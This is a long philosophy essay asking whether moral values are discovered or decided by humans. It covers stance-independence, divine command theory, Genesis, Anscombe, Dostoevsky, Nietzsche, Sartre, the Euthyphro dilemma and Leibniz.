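# Are Moral Values Discovered or Decided by Humans? The Debate over Moral Objectivity and Divine Authority

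## What does it mean to ask whether moral values are discovered or decided?

The debate over moral objectivity is about whether anything is good or bad, right or wrong, independently of what humans think. Some people hold that humans discover moral truths, much as they discover what a mineral is made of, and that a whole society can get them wrong. Others hold that humans make morality, as they make laws and money, or that there are no moral truths at all. The claim that morality comes from God, common among religious believers, does not fit neatly into either camp.

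This question belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. For example, metaethicists ask what sort of fact it would be if eating meat were wrong, but leave open whether it is wrong. Philosophers have argued about such questions since Plato, though *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay, 2007) dates the contemporary dispute to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903).

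The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the contrast with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon, and would be even if everyone believed otherwise. It is also worth $1,000, but it would be worth less if everyone thought it was. The question is whether the wrongness of cruelty is more like the diamond's composition or its price.

The price is a fact. Someone who sells the diamond for $10 has made a mistake, and no person or committee chose the $1,000 price. So morality could depend on humans and still be real, without anyone being able to change it at will.

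### Who does the deciding?

"Decided by humans" can mean at least four things. The crudest is that each person decides, so that the wrongness of cruelty, for me, is nothing more than my disapproval of it. Critics of man-made morality usually have this version in mind. It is a poor target because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no professional philosopher thinks choosing values is like choosing a favourite ice cream.

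A society might instead decide moral values through its customs and shared standards. This is the usual form of moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or society. Sayre-McCord (2013) notes in *Realism, Moral* that some relativists use the standards of the judging person's community, while others use those of the community of the person being judged. If a modern European condemns a Roman slaveholder, the first group would assess that claim by modern European standards and the second by Roman ones.

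Other theories hold that idealised agents decide moral values. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act's moral status depends on how an "ideal observer", someone who knows everything and has no stake in the matter, would react to it. Ronald Milo appeals to the choices of an imaginary group of rational people drawing up a contract. Such views are often called constructivism, which holds that moral truths are whatever agents would accept from some specified practical standpoint. These reactions and choices are hypothetical, and every actual human could be wrong about them, so people would still have a good deal to discover about values that are "decided" in this sense.

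Last, people sometimes say that morality comes from human nature. Philippa Foot and other modern followers of Aristotle hold that what is good for human beings depends on the kind of creature they are. On this view, morality does depend on humans, because different creatures would have a different good. But nobody chose human nature or can change it by law, so it is misleading to group this view with the others. Its defenders think that humans discover what is good for them, often after getting it wrong.

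### Stance-independence

"Does morality depend on us?" is too imprecise a question, and "Is morality mind-dependent?" is only slightly better. Nearly every moral theory makes right and wrong depend on minds in some way. Classic utilitarians tie obligation to happiness, which is a mental state, and whether a shove was an assault depends partly on what the person who did it intended. If this kind of dependence made morality subjective, hardly any moral theory would count as objectivist.

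Philosophers sharpen the question by asking about stances. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo uses "stance" to mean an attitude or the act of taking one up, whether actual or hypothetical. A moral fact is *stance-independent* if it holds regardless of what any person or group thinks, feels or agrees to, or would under idealised conditions. Without the clause about idealised conditions, a morality based on the attitudes of Firth's ideal observer would count as stance-independent simply because the observer does not exist.

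People who believe in stance-independent morality can still say that torture is wrong because it hurts, as a utilitarian would, and can give that pain as much weight as they like. On Elizabeth Tropman's 2018 account, a moral fact is not objective if it depends only on someone's belief or attitude about the act's being wrong, or on someone's attitude towards the act. The victim's pain is part of what the torturer does, whereas onlookers' approval is a judgment about it.

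The line is not perfectly sharp. Firth described the ideal observer theory as objectivist, and in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) develops a kind of objectivity for people who think morality rests on attitudes, in which a claim is objective if it holds from every standpoint. Gideon Rosen looked for a principle behind talk of objectivity and concluded in 1994 that there may be nothing to discuss. That seems too pessimistic, because "wrong because my society forbids it" and "wrong whatever anyone forbids" are different claims, even though some cases are hard to classify.

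The same difficulty affects the term "moral realism". Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005, last revised July 2026) defines it minimally, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Sayre-McCord accepts that a relativist can be a realist on this definition, provided the relativist thinks that moral judgements report facts about what some set of standards requires. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reject minimal definitions and define realism more strongly, as belief in a moral reality "not of our own creation".

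From here on, "moral realism" has the stronger sense that some moral claims are true and that what makes them true is independent of human stances. "Moral anti-realism" is the denial of that. The minimal definition separates people who think moral claims can be true from people who think they cannot. But it groups someone who thinks a society can make slavery right by accepting it with someone who thinks slavery is wrong whatever anyone accepts, and their disagreement is the one at issue here. Sayre-McCord objects to the stronger sense that if realism always required independence from minds, nobody could be a realist about psychology. Requiring independence only from people's verdicts on the matter in question largely answers this objection. Whether Ann is depressed is a fact about her mind, but not a fact about anyone's opinion on whether she is depressed.

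### One rule for everyone, and rules without exceptions

People often use "objective morality" to mean a morality that is the same for everyone, or one that allows no exceptions. Both are separate ideas. *Universality* means that one set of rules applies to all people. *Absolutism*, as the word will serve here, means that a rule has no exceptions. (Some philosophers use "absolutism" for the denial of relativism, which is closer to universality.)

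Objective rules need not be universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that different duties apply to different castes because that is just how the universe is. The belief is repugnant, but it does not make morality depend on anyone's opinion. Universal rules can also depend on someone's stance, since Firth's ideal observer would set one standard for all humans.

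Right and wrong can depend on the situation, as people often say, without being a matter of opinion. The right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight and age, and what cures one person may kill another, yet a doctor can get the dose wrong even if the hospital believes it is right. Similarly, it may be right to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital, and cruelty itself might be justified in some case where one has to "be cruel to be kind". A rule with no exceptions, on the other hand, can still be made up, for example by a dictator.

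We can tell dependence on circumstances from dependence on opinion by holding the circumstances fixed and changing only what people think of the act. Moral Apologetics' *If God Is the Source of Morality* uses the example of a mad scientist who hands out pills. If the pills made everyone prefer orange, orange would become everyone's favourite colour, but if they made everyone believe that 2+2=5, that would still be false. The test needs some care because opinions and customs can themselves be among the circumstances. For example, showing the sole of one's shoe is an insult in some places only because of custom, but it doesn't follow that insulting people is wrong only because of custom.

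### Grounds, knowledge and motives

Jeffrey's *God and Morality* separates three questions that people regularly conflate in public arguments about God and morality. The question of grounding is what makes an act such as theft wrong. The question of knowledge is how anyone can tell that it is wrong. The question of motivation is what moves people to refrain from it and whether it is rational for them to do so.

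When a believer says that without God there would be no right and wrong, an atheist might reply that plenty of atheists are kind and honest. The reply may be true, but it is about what motivates people, while the believer was talking about what grounds morality. Similarly, someone can learn from scripture that theft is wrong without scripture being what makes it wrong, just as students learn from textbooks that water is H2O. Theists who argue that God grounds morality usually grant all this. In Reasonable Faith's *Theistic Ethics and Mind-Dependence* (2014), the philosopher William Lane Craig, a prominent defender of theistic ethics, adds that theists and atheists even mean the same thing by "good". His claim is about what goodness rests on.

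Heaven and hell mostly concern people's motives for acting morally. Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends moral realism without God, observes in *Groundless Morals* that fear of divine punishment gives a person a prudential reason to obey but does not explain why disobedience would be morally wrong. An armed robber's threat also gives people a prudential reason to obey, without making it wrong to disobey.

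An answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others. Someone could believe in stance-independent moral facts and still think no one can ever know them, since everyone could be mistaken about facts that don't depend on people's opinions. Whether people behave worse once they stop believing in objective morality is an empirical question without an obvious answer. If they do, that would be a reason to regret the loss of the belief, but not evidence that the belief was true.

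### God and human stances as two separate questions

Whether morality depends on human stances is a separate question from whether it depends on God, and someone can answer no to both. In popular debate, the choice tends to be between God and humans as the source of morality, which leaves out this position.

| View | Main claim | Depends on human stances? | Depends on God? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnaturalist realism | Moral facts are a kind of their own, beyond natural science | No | No |
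| Naturalist realism | Moral facts are natural facts, for instance about what humans need to flourish | No | No |
| Theistic natural law theory | Moral norms follow from human nature, which God created | No | Yes, on God as creator |
| Goodness as God's nature | God's character is the standard of goodness | No | Yes, on what God is like |
| Divine command theory | God's commands make acts obligatory or wrong | No | Yes, on God's will |
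| Individual subjectivism | Each person's attitudes fix what is right for that person | Yes | No |
| Cultural relativism | A society's standards fix what is right | Yes | No |
| Constructivism, ideal observer theory | What suitably placed agents would accept fixes what is right | Yes, in idealised form | No |
| Expressivism | Moral claims express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe facts | The question does not arise in the usual way | The same |
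| Error theory | Moral claims try to report facts, but there are none | There is nothing to depend on anything | The same |

No view in the table has a yes in both columns, but the view that God commands people to follow whatever rules their society makes would. That view is plausible for a rule like driving on the left, but much less plausible for the rule against murder.

A few of these classifications are open to dispute. Some self-described realists regard certain forms of constructivism as defences of realism, and Finlay classes T. M. Scanlon, a well-known constructivist, as a realist because Scanlon's theory ultimately rests on facts about reasons that nobody constructs. The view that morality "depends on God" also comes in different strengths. Jeffrey distinguishes three claims, from strongest to weakest: that God *necessarily* figures in any successful explanation of fundamental moral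 truths, that God *in fact* does, and that God *possibly* does. A theist who accepts the second claim but not the first can allow that something else might have explained those truths.

### Is a morality that depends on God objective?

Reference works disagree about whether divine command theory makes morality objective or conventional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* lists an objective foundation for morality among the theory's possible advantages. *Meta-Ethics*, a textbook chapter, classes the theory as a kind of conventionalism in which the convention is "just God's rather than ours".

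David Brink takes the textbook's side in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (2006), which defines ethics as objective if there are moral truths that hold independently of the beliefs and attitudes of "appraisers", the people who make moral judgements. Brink's argument for wanting objectivity is that people are fallible. They might fail to accept or live up to moral standards, so the standards cannot just be whatever people think. Brink then applies this definition to theological voluntarism, the view that some moral status, usually obligation, depends on an act of God's will. Divine command theory is the form of voluntarism in which that act is a command. Brink concludes that if God's attitudes make things right, voluntarism is "just subjectivism at the highest level".

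The theologian Matthew Flannagan has a good reply in Moral Apologetics' *Can a Divine command theory account for the objectivity of moral requirements?* "Appraisers" might mean actual human beings, with their biases and limited information, or it might mean any mind. The argument from fallibility shows that moral truth must be independent of appraisers who make mistakes. God, as theists conceive of God, makes none, so the argument gives no reason to think moral truth must be independent of God too. This reply seems right, but theists do not always notice that it also applies to Firth's ideal observer, who makes no mistakes either. A theist who defends divine commands this way can hardly dismiss ideal observer theories as subjective, and Flannagan does note how alike the two theories are.

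*M. Huemer's Criticism of Divine Command Theory* (Craig, 2025) defends the view that God's nature grounds moral values and God's commands constitute moral duties. On this view, values are independent of God's attitudes, but duties are not. Craig proposes redefining "objective" to mean independent of human or finite observers, which would let duties count as objective too. Huemer objects that physical facts, the model of objectivity, do not consist in any observer's attitudes. Craig answers that simultaneity is relative to the observer in special relativity, and that on theism physical things also depend on God's will.

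Neither answer quite meets the objection. Simultaneity depends on an observer's motion, not on what the observer thinks. A planet could owe its existence to God without its roundness consisting in God's opinion of its shape. Craig's earlier test, from 2014, is better. On that test, something is subjective if a mind's activity generates it, like a dream or a story, but not merely because it requires that some mind exist. Goodness that rests on God's character is then objective. Duties that consist in God's commands seem less clearly objective, since commanding is something a mind does.

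Both sides agree that if divine command theory is true, moral duties depend on God's mind but not on human stances, so no person or society can make cruelty permissible by approving of it. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether to call such duties "objective", which is partly a matter of definition. The harder question, known as the Euthyphro dilemma, is whether God has reasons for commanding one thing rather than another and, if so, what the command adds to those reasons.

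### What would make it true that slavery was wrong?

Take the sentence "Slavery was wrong even where everyone accepted it." (Historically "everyone" is a stretch, as enslaved people ran away and rebelled, but suppose a society in which even they had come to accept it.)

For a nonnaturalist realist, the sentence is true because owning a person is the kind of act that is wrong, and the society had missed this. A naturalist like Foot would say it is true because of what slavery does to creatures who need to direct their own lives, and a natural law theorist would agree and add that God made them that way. For a divine command theorist, it is true if God forbade slavery. How people can know whether God did is a question about knowledge, and Christians in the nineteenth-century United States argued both sides from the same Bible.

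On individual subjectivism, the answer varies with the speaker. An abolitionist who asserts the sentence and a contented slaveholder who denies it both say something true, and they don't contradict each other. On relativism, the answer depends on whose society counts. If it is the speaker's, a modern speaker can truly say that the slaveholders did wrong. If it is the slaveholders' own, the sentence is false, unless that society had deeper principles that condemned its practice.

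Constructivists can call the sentence true. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place in it they would occupy, and it is hard to see them agreeing to a scheme in which they might turn out to be property. What the actual society accepted doesn't change that. Expressivists can also call the sentence true. Simon Blackburn, who defends a sophisticated view related to expressivism, would accept the claim that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and would take it to express an opposition to slavery that extends to societies that approve of it. Only error theorists have to say that the sentence is not true. This does not mean that slavery was permissible, because on error theory nothing is morally permissible either, and an error theorist may hate slavery as much as anyone.

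So someone can agree that slavery was wrong even where everyone accepted it without being a moral realist. Realists and constructivists can disagree, however, about whether slavery would be wrong even if fully informed and impartial people accepted it. A realist can say yes. A constructivist who ties wrongness to the judgement of such people must either say no or argue that they would never accept it. Theists divide in much the same way over whether slavery would be wrong even if God accepted it. Those who think that wrongness consists in God's prohibition must either grant that slavery would have been permissible had God allowed it or, as Craig does with the torture of children, insist that an essentially loving God could not have allowed it.

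## Why is the question so often treated as one about God's authority?

Arguments about moral objectivity often turn into arguments about who gets to decide what is moral. Religious writers accuse secular people of putting themselves in God's place, and secular writers object to taking orders from a being they don't believe in. Both sides tend to assume that somebody must decide what is good and evil, and that only God or humans could do so. Much of the long history of that assumption goes back to one phrase in the Book of Genesis.

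### The tree in the garden

In Genesis 2, God lets the first man eat from every tree in the garden of Eden except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and warns him that he will die if he eats from it. A snake then tells the woman that she and the man won't die. In the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' translation, *Genesis, Chapter 3*, the snake promises that they will be "like gods, who know good and evil". The couple eat the fruit, notice that they are naked and hide, and God expels them.

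Readers have never agreed on what the knowledge of good and evil is, and a note in the U.S. Catholic bishops' *Genesis, Chapter 2* calls the meaning disputed. If it is the ability to tell right from wrong, which is the most obvious reading, then God punishes two people for something they could not have known was wrong. A post on Oxford University Press's blog accepts this consequence and argues that Adam and Eve knew they were disobeying, but their disobedience cannot have been wicked because they did not yet understand wickedness. A Catholic teaching handout from the University of the Incarnate Word in Texas argues instead that God had already given the man the ability to tell good from evil, so the tree must stand for something else.

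Another reading takes "good and evil" to mean "everything", much as someone who searches high and low searches everywhere. In *Eating from the Tree That Causes Insight*, a Heidelberg dissertation, Hamilton (2022) argues against this from how the Hebrew Bible uses similar phrases elsewhere. In Deuteronomy 1:39, small children do not yet know good and bad. Barzillai, an old man who turns down King David's invitation to court, says he can no longer tell them apart, and he is unlikely to mean that he once knew everything. Adam and Eve also do not seem to know everything after they eat.

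The third reading makes the story about authority, because it takes the fruit to stand for the right to decide what is good and evil. A note in the *New Jerusalem Bible* (1985), which the Jehovah's Witnesses quote in their Watchtower Online Library, calls this "a claim to complete moral independence" by which humans refuse to accept that they are creatures. The UIW handout also concludes that the fruit stands for the power to decide.

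Hamilton's own view is similar but differs in an important way. Hamilton translates the phrase as "good and bad", since the Hebrew word for "bad" also covers things like poor-quality fruit. The dissertation defines the knowledge as the capacity to judge for oneself what is good or bad and to act on that judgement. People gain this capacity as they grow up. In a text from Qumran, where the Dead Sea Scrolls were found, a man is expected to have it at twenty. Solomon asks God for a superior version of it so that he can govern well.

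To "decide" can mean to judge what is already true or to make something true. A jury decides in the first sense whether a defendant stole a car, which is why it can convict an innocent person. A parliament decides in the second sense when it sets a speed limit. In Hamilton's account, Adam and Eve gain the ability to decide in the first sense. But the story shows that humans cannot *make* things good or evil only if the tree stands for deciding in the second sense.

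Genesis 3:22 makes the third reading harder to defend. There God says that the man has become like one of the heavenly beings, knowing good and bad. If this knowledge were the power to make things good by decree, God would be saying that humans now have that power, which no Christian defender of the third reading believes. Defenders can reply that the couple only claimed the power, but "knowledge" is an odd word for a false claim. Parallels elsewhere in the Hebrew Bible also fit independent judgement much better than the creation of values.

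In *Knowing good and evil*, a doctoral thesis at St Andrews, Walton argues that the familiar picture of a perfect world corrupted by evil comes from the Hellenistic period and does not fit the original setting of Genesis. But Genesis influenced the modern debate through what later Christians took it to mean, whether or not they were right.

### John Paul II on freedom and moral law

The clearest modern use of the passage is in John Paul II's papal letter on moral theology, *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), which quotes the prohibition from Genesis 2 and concludes that "the power to decide what is good and what is evil" belongs to God alone (section 35). The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (USCCB edition) gives a similar but more cautious interpretation, in which the tree evokes the limits that humans, as creatures, must freely recognise.

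John Paul II was arguing against modern thinkers who treat freedom as the source of values and individual conscience as infallible, so that a moral judgement is true merely because it is sincere. He also rejected a subtler view, held by some Catholic theologians, that human reason lays down the rules for life in this world and God is the author of those rules only in the sense that he authorised humans to write them.

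John Paul II still gives human reason a large role. In section 40, he says that reason discovers and applies the moral law, and he calls the natural law a properly human law because people can grasp it with their own understanding. But the autonomy of reason "cannot mean that reason itself creates values and moral norms". Conscience applies a general knowledge of the good to a particular case and does not make the moral law.

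It is less clear that God is a parliament either. Immediately after denying humans the power to decide, the pope writes that God "knows perfectly what is good for man" and proposes this good in the commandments out of love. In section 41 he adds that if morality meant imposing norms unrelated to a person's good, it would be a form of alienation. Someone who knows what is good for people and tells them sounds more like a wise doctor than a legislator. So "God decides" is a misleading summary of *Veritatis Splendor*, even though section 35 nearly says it in those words. (Medieval theologians had already fought over how much depends on God's will and how much on human nature.)

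Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV warns of Western 'paradox' on individual freedom* (2026) covers a September speech in which Leo XIV, the current pope, complained that people increasingly present freedom as "absolute autonomy", without moral or natural limits. He had made the same point that May in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. At his general audience on the day of the speech, he cited the Second Vatican Council's warning that people must not lose sight of the "divine source" of the values they prize today (Leo XIV, 2026, *Full text of Pope Leo XIV's Sept. 9 general audience*). These warnings about what happens when people forget God are easy to hear as "either God or us", but they do not add a new argument that values need a divine source.

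### Anscombe's argument about "ought"

One philosophical argument linking morality to God's authority starts from moral language. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, G. E. M. Anscombe (1958) argues that words like "obligation" and the moral "ought" made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver, and have had no real content since people stopped believing in one. Anscombe was a Catholic, but her argument does not assume that God exists.

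Anscombe's argument begins with an "ought" that she considers harmless. A machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil, and a plant needs water because it won't flourish without it. These are facts even if nobody cares about the machine or the plant. Aristotle discussed human beings in much the same way. He could call an act unjust or disgraceful, but he had no general term corresponding to our "morally wrong".

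The modern moral "ought" is different, according to Anscombe, because it sounds like a verdict of guilty or not guilty. She traces this to Christianity, which took its ethics from the Torah and thought of the virtues as required by God's law, as the Stoics had also done in their way. Over many centuries, "ought" came to mean "is bound" or "is obliged", as by a law. She argues that one cannot think of ethics in this way without believing in God as a lawgiver. When that belief lapsed, people kept using the words with the same solemn emphasis. Anscombe compares this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still calls people "criminal". Only a special feeling about the word would remain, and she thinks the moral "ought" likewise has "mere mesmeric force".

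Anscombe quickly considers what else could replace the lawgiver and is scathing about most of the candidates. People's consciences can lead them to do vile things, and so can the norms of their society. She compares Kant's idea of legislating for oneself to calling every decision a vote that one wins 1–0. Following the "laws" of nature might mean eating the weak. A contract binds people who have agreed to it, but it is strange to suppose that they all agreed without knowing it. Human virtues might supply a norm, as a full set of teeth is the norm for humans, but that kind of norm is not a law. Anscombe concludes that philosophers who don't believe in a divine lawgiver should stop saying "morally wrong" and say "unjust" or "untruthful" instead.

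Anscombe thought an act could be unjust whether or not God exists, though people sometimes take her argument to mean that nothing is wrong without God. On her view, having an innocent person convicted is unjust simply because of what it is. Someone who is tempted to do it in an actual crisis is only human, but someone who thinks in advance that it might be an option "shows a corrupt mind". Atheists can know that such an act is unjust, but they can't coherently add that it also breaks a law that nobody made.

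The main reply is that a concept's origin does not determine what it requires now. "Atom" once meant something that cannot be split, and physicists kept the word after splitting one because they knew enough about atoms to drop that part of the idea. Similarly, people might first have thought of obligations as God's orders and later come to understand them as, for example, especially weighty reasons that arise from what we owe each other. This reply shows that Anscombe's history is not enough, but it doesn't show that "ought" is more like "atom" than like "criminal" in the society without courts. Showing that would require an account of what "ought" means now.

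Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral ‘Ought’*, answers with an example. Beth tells Albert that he ought to look after his health because he wants to be a snooker champion, and Clara says he ought to because his young children depend on him. They seem to give different reasons for the same conclusion. If so, the moral "ought" is the ordinary "ought" supported by moral reasons, and it doesn't need a special sense that could have been lost.

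Irwin also thinks the history is wrong. Thomas Aquinas and Francisco Suárez, both major Catholic writers on natural law, believed in divine legislation, but they distinguished what we ought to do from what a legislator obliges us to do. Suárez held that when God's law forbids something because it is bad, we already have a duty to avoid it, and the law adds a further obligation. Both also thought there was a moral reason to obey God. Anscombe dismisses the demand for such a reason as like asking for a verdict on whether to accept verdicts, but Aquinas and Suárez evidently thought the demand made sense.

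Irwin also argues that Anscombe's position is inconsistent because it treats "ought" as an old concept that has become unintelligible. If "ought" still means "required by divine law", then atheists who use it are saying something intelligible but false. If it now only expresses a feeling, it is a different concept, and it is intelligible, just as "boo" and "hurrah" are.

I think these objections defeat the claim that moral obligation is *unintelligible* without God. They may not defeat the weaker claim that being obliged involves being answerable to someone, and that this is harder to explain if nobody is there to hold us to it. Suárez's view that legislation adds something gives the weaker claim some support. But that claim is about obligation in particular, and doesn't make injustice or cruelty any less bad if there is no God.

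### Dostoevsky, Nietzsche and Sartre

"If God does not exist, everything is permitted" is probably the most famous sentence in this debate. People usually attribute it to Dostoevsky, but it condenses several speeches in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), all by characters whom Dostoevsky does not simply endorse. Early in the novel, an acquaintance reports Ivan Karamazov's theory that no law of nature makes people love one another, and that they have done so only because they believed in immortality. Without that belief, love would dry up and nothing would be immoral, not even cannibalism. Ivan confirms that this is his view. Later his brother Dmitri asks what will become of people without God and a future life, since everything would then be permitted. The servant Smerdyakov, who murders the brothers' father, tells Ivan that Ivan taught him there is no virtue without God.

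Ivan's theory is about immortality at least as much as about God, and it starts from motivation. He thinks people who expect no afterlife will stop loving their neighbours. Even if that prediction is true, it doesn't establish his further claim that nothing would then *be* immoral. In the novel, Rakitin, a cynical young seminarian, replies that humanity can live for virtue without immortality, out of love for freedom, equality and fraternity. Dostoevsky undercuts him by later having him tell Dmitri that a clever man can do as he likes.

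Nietzsche's "God is dead" comes from *The Gay Science* (1882), where a madman announces it in a marketplace to people who already don't believe in God. They laugh at him, and he complains that they have not grasped what they have lost. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche makes the same complaint about the English novelist George Eliot and others who gave up the Christian God but kept Christian morality. He says that Christianity is a system and that its morality is a command that stands or falls with belief in God. His argument closely resembles the one Anscombe made seventy years later, though he shows far less regret.

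But Nietzsche is talking about *Christian* morality. He thought other moralities had existed before it, ranked some above others, and wanted philosophers to create new values. The line "nothing is true, everything is permitted", which people also quote as his creed, appears in *On the Genealogy of Morality* as the secret motto of the medieval Order of Assassins.

Jean-Paul Sartre endorsed the line that everything is permitted if God does not exist, and helped to make it famous as Dostoevsky's. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he calls it the starting point of existentialism. Sartre describes some French professors of around 1880 who wanted to abolish God with as little disruption as possible, keeping honesty and other values as if they were written in an empty heaven. He replies that no good can exist before human choice, because there is no infinite and perfect consciousness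 to think it.

Sartre assumes without argument that the good would have to exist in someone's thought, which the professors denied. He also says, near the end of the lecture, that God's existence would change nothing. Someone who hears a voice must still judge whether it is an angel's, and so remains responsible for the choice. On his view, humans would have to decide for themselves even if God existed, so he offers little support for the view that only God can save us from having to.

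### Two current arguments

Christopher Reese cites Sartre in support of his argument in an undated article for the C.S. Lewis Institute, a Christian organisation in Virginia. He quotes Sartre on how distressing it is that God does not exist, but omits Sartre's later remark that God would make no difference.

Reese agrees that many atheists are good people, but says the issue is what grounds morality. He argues that without a "higher authority" than individual or group opinion, moral judgements must be subjective. But the truth about something doesn't generally depend on there being an authority on it. He also argues that good and evil do not exist on a naturalistic view, because there are no good or evil atoms. But there are no healthy atoms either, and doctors can still be right about who is ill.

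The argument then shifts. Reese quotes the atheist philosopher Julian Baggini as saying that in a godless universe people can reject morality "without external sanction". This is about motivation. Near the end he says that sin has corrupted our moral intuitions and that we need guidance from scripture, which is about knowledge. All three claims might be true, but the second and third do nothing for the first. Reese's central claim is that God is the only plausible candidate for an objective standard, and for this he mainly offers a list of atheists who agree. Atheists who disagree, such as Michael Huemer, are not on it. (More developed moral arguments for God try to rule out the alternatives.)

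*Atheists don't need God to be good* (Line, 2026), a secular article on the Freethought Now blog, has a similar problem. It opens with a question that atheists often hear, "Where do you get your morals?" This could be about what makes things right, how atheists know what is right, or how they came by their beliefs. Line takes it to mean that nothing could motivate people to be good without heaven, hell or commandments, and answers that empathy does. That is a fair reply to a believer who has said that atheists have no reason to care about anyone, but it doesn't address the question of grounding, which is the one Reese cares about.

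Line then cites a recent survey in which Americans without a religion were more likely than white evangelicals to call empathy a foundational moral value. The survey measured what these groups value, not whether empathy makes anything right or is a reliable guide, since people can feel a great deal of empathy for their own side and very little for its victims. The survey also used a version of the two-way choice, because the alternative to calling empathy foundational was to agree that it can become dangerous when it leads people away from a society guided by "God's truth".

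### Facts that nobody decided

"Who decides?" is a good question when someone has to set the school curriculum or a court has to have the last word on what a statute means. It is also a fair question about moral disputes in a country where people have different religions. But a fair procedure for settling disputes can still give the wrong answer, unless the right answer is just whatever the procedure produces.

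Many things are true without anyone having decided them, such as that seventeen is a prime number or that lead is poisonous. Governments allowed people to put lead in water pipes, paint and petrol, and it still damaged children's brains. Moral realists who do not appeal to God think that cruelty is likewise wrong without God or any human having made it so. They may be mistaken, and they need to explain what such facts are and how anyone could know them. But showing that humans cannot make cruelty right does not show that God can, and showing that there is no God does not show that humans decide whether cruelty is wrong.

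Believers can also hold that cruelty is wrong whether or not God forbids it. A God who knows everything would know that cruelty is wrong, just as God would know that seventeen is prime, and people would have excellent reason to listen. God would then have authority because God cannot be mistaken, and would use the commandments to tell people what was already wrong.

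## Is an act good because God commands it, or commanded because it is good?

If God's commandments only tell people what was already wrong, then something other than God's command makes cruelty wrong. Many believers accept this. Others think it reduces God to a messenger for a law God did not make, and hold that cruelty is wrong because God forbids it. The choice between these views is called the Euthyphro dilemma, after a short dialogue Plato wrote in the early fourth century BC.

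### Plato's argument

Socrates is about to face trial for impiety when he runs into Euthyphro, who has come to court to prosecute his own father. A servant had killed one of the family's slaves. Euthyphro's father tied the servant up and sent someone to ask the religious authorities what to do, and the man died before the answer came. Most Athenians would have thought it shocking for a son to prosecute his father over this. Euthyphro is certain that it is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is. (Translators render the Greek word, *hosion*, as either "pious" or "holy".)

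Euthyphro answers that the pious is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the Greek gods quarrel. He says that people can settle disagreements about numbers by doing the arithmetic and disagreements about weight by using scales, but disagreements about right and wrong make them enemies. If the gods are like this too, some of them will love what others hate. In the translation in the Perseus Digital Library, Socrates remarks that punishing one's father might please Zeus but offend Cronus, the father Zeus overthrew. Euthyphro then revises his answer to say that the pious is what *all* the gods love. Because of this revision, the argument that follows also applies to a single God, who has no other gods to disagree with.

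Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro doesn't understand the question, so Socrates compares loving to carrying. A bucket becomes a carried thing only when Ann picks it up, so its being a carried thing isn't the reason she carries it. Leading and seeing work the same way. Benjamin Jowett's introduction to Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro* explains that the act comes before the state.

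With "god-loved" as the counterpart of "carried", the argument goes like this:

1. A thing is god-loved because the gods love it. They don't love it because it is god-loved.
2. The gods love the pious because it is pious. It isn't pious because they love it.
3. Suppose that being pious and being god-loved are the same thing. Then we can swap one for the other.
4. Making the swap in step 2, we get that the gods love the god-loved because it is god-loved, which contradicts step 1.
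5. Making the swap in step 1, we get that the pious is pious because the gods love it, which contradicts step 2.
6. So being pious and being god-loved are different things.

Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has told him something that happens to the pious, namely that the gods love it, but not what it is.

Swapping one term for another after "because" can make a true explanation false. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, blood circulates because of the heart, not the kidneys. So the argument doesn't refute someone who claims only that the gods love all pious acts and no others. It works against Euthyphro because he was trying to say what piety *is*, and two expressions for the same feature should be interchangeable in explanations.

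The weak point is step 2, because Socrates doesn't argue for it. He asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious or for some other reason, and Euthyphro accepts the first answer. Euthyphro could have said that the gods have some other reason, or none. When judges give a novel a prize for being funny, their decision makes it a prizewinner, but they didn't choose it for being a prizewinner. The gods might likewise love certain acts because those acts are kind, and make them pious by loving them. Some modern defenders of divine commands say something similar about obligation.

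Plato's argument establishes that if the gods love the pious because it is pious, then their love doesn't explain why it is pious. It doesn't follow that piety has nothing to do with the gods. Later in the dialogue, Euthyphro suggests that piety is a kind of service to them. If he is right, there could be no piety without gods, even though their love is not what makes an act pious.

### Leibniz's version

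The version modern readers know best is about goodness and justice rather than piety, and the will of one God rather than the love of many. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz states it at the start of *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, written in about 1702–3. He says everyone agrees that whatever God wills is good and just, but asks whether God's will is what makes it so, or whether its goodness and justice are God's reason for willing it. This question is harder for a believer than Plato's, because it would not be surprising if piety depended on gods, but kindness to a neighbour doesn't obviously depend on them.

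Leibniz thought that principles of justice were eternal truths, like those of arithmetic, and that no will could change them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he held throughout his career that justice is founded on reason and not on the will of any superior, even God.

Leibniz gives his reasons in *Discourse on Metaphysics*, which he wrote in 1686 partly against René Descartes, who held that even the truths of geometry depend on God's will. Leibniz begins with Genesis, where God looks at the finished creation and sees that it is good. If "good" just meant "made by God", God would not have needed to look. Leibniz also asks why we should praise God for what he has done if he would have been equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite. Finally, he thinks that anyone who wills something must already have a reason for willing it. God's choices then depend on what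 God already knows to be good, so they can't be what makes it good.

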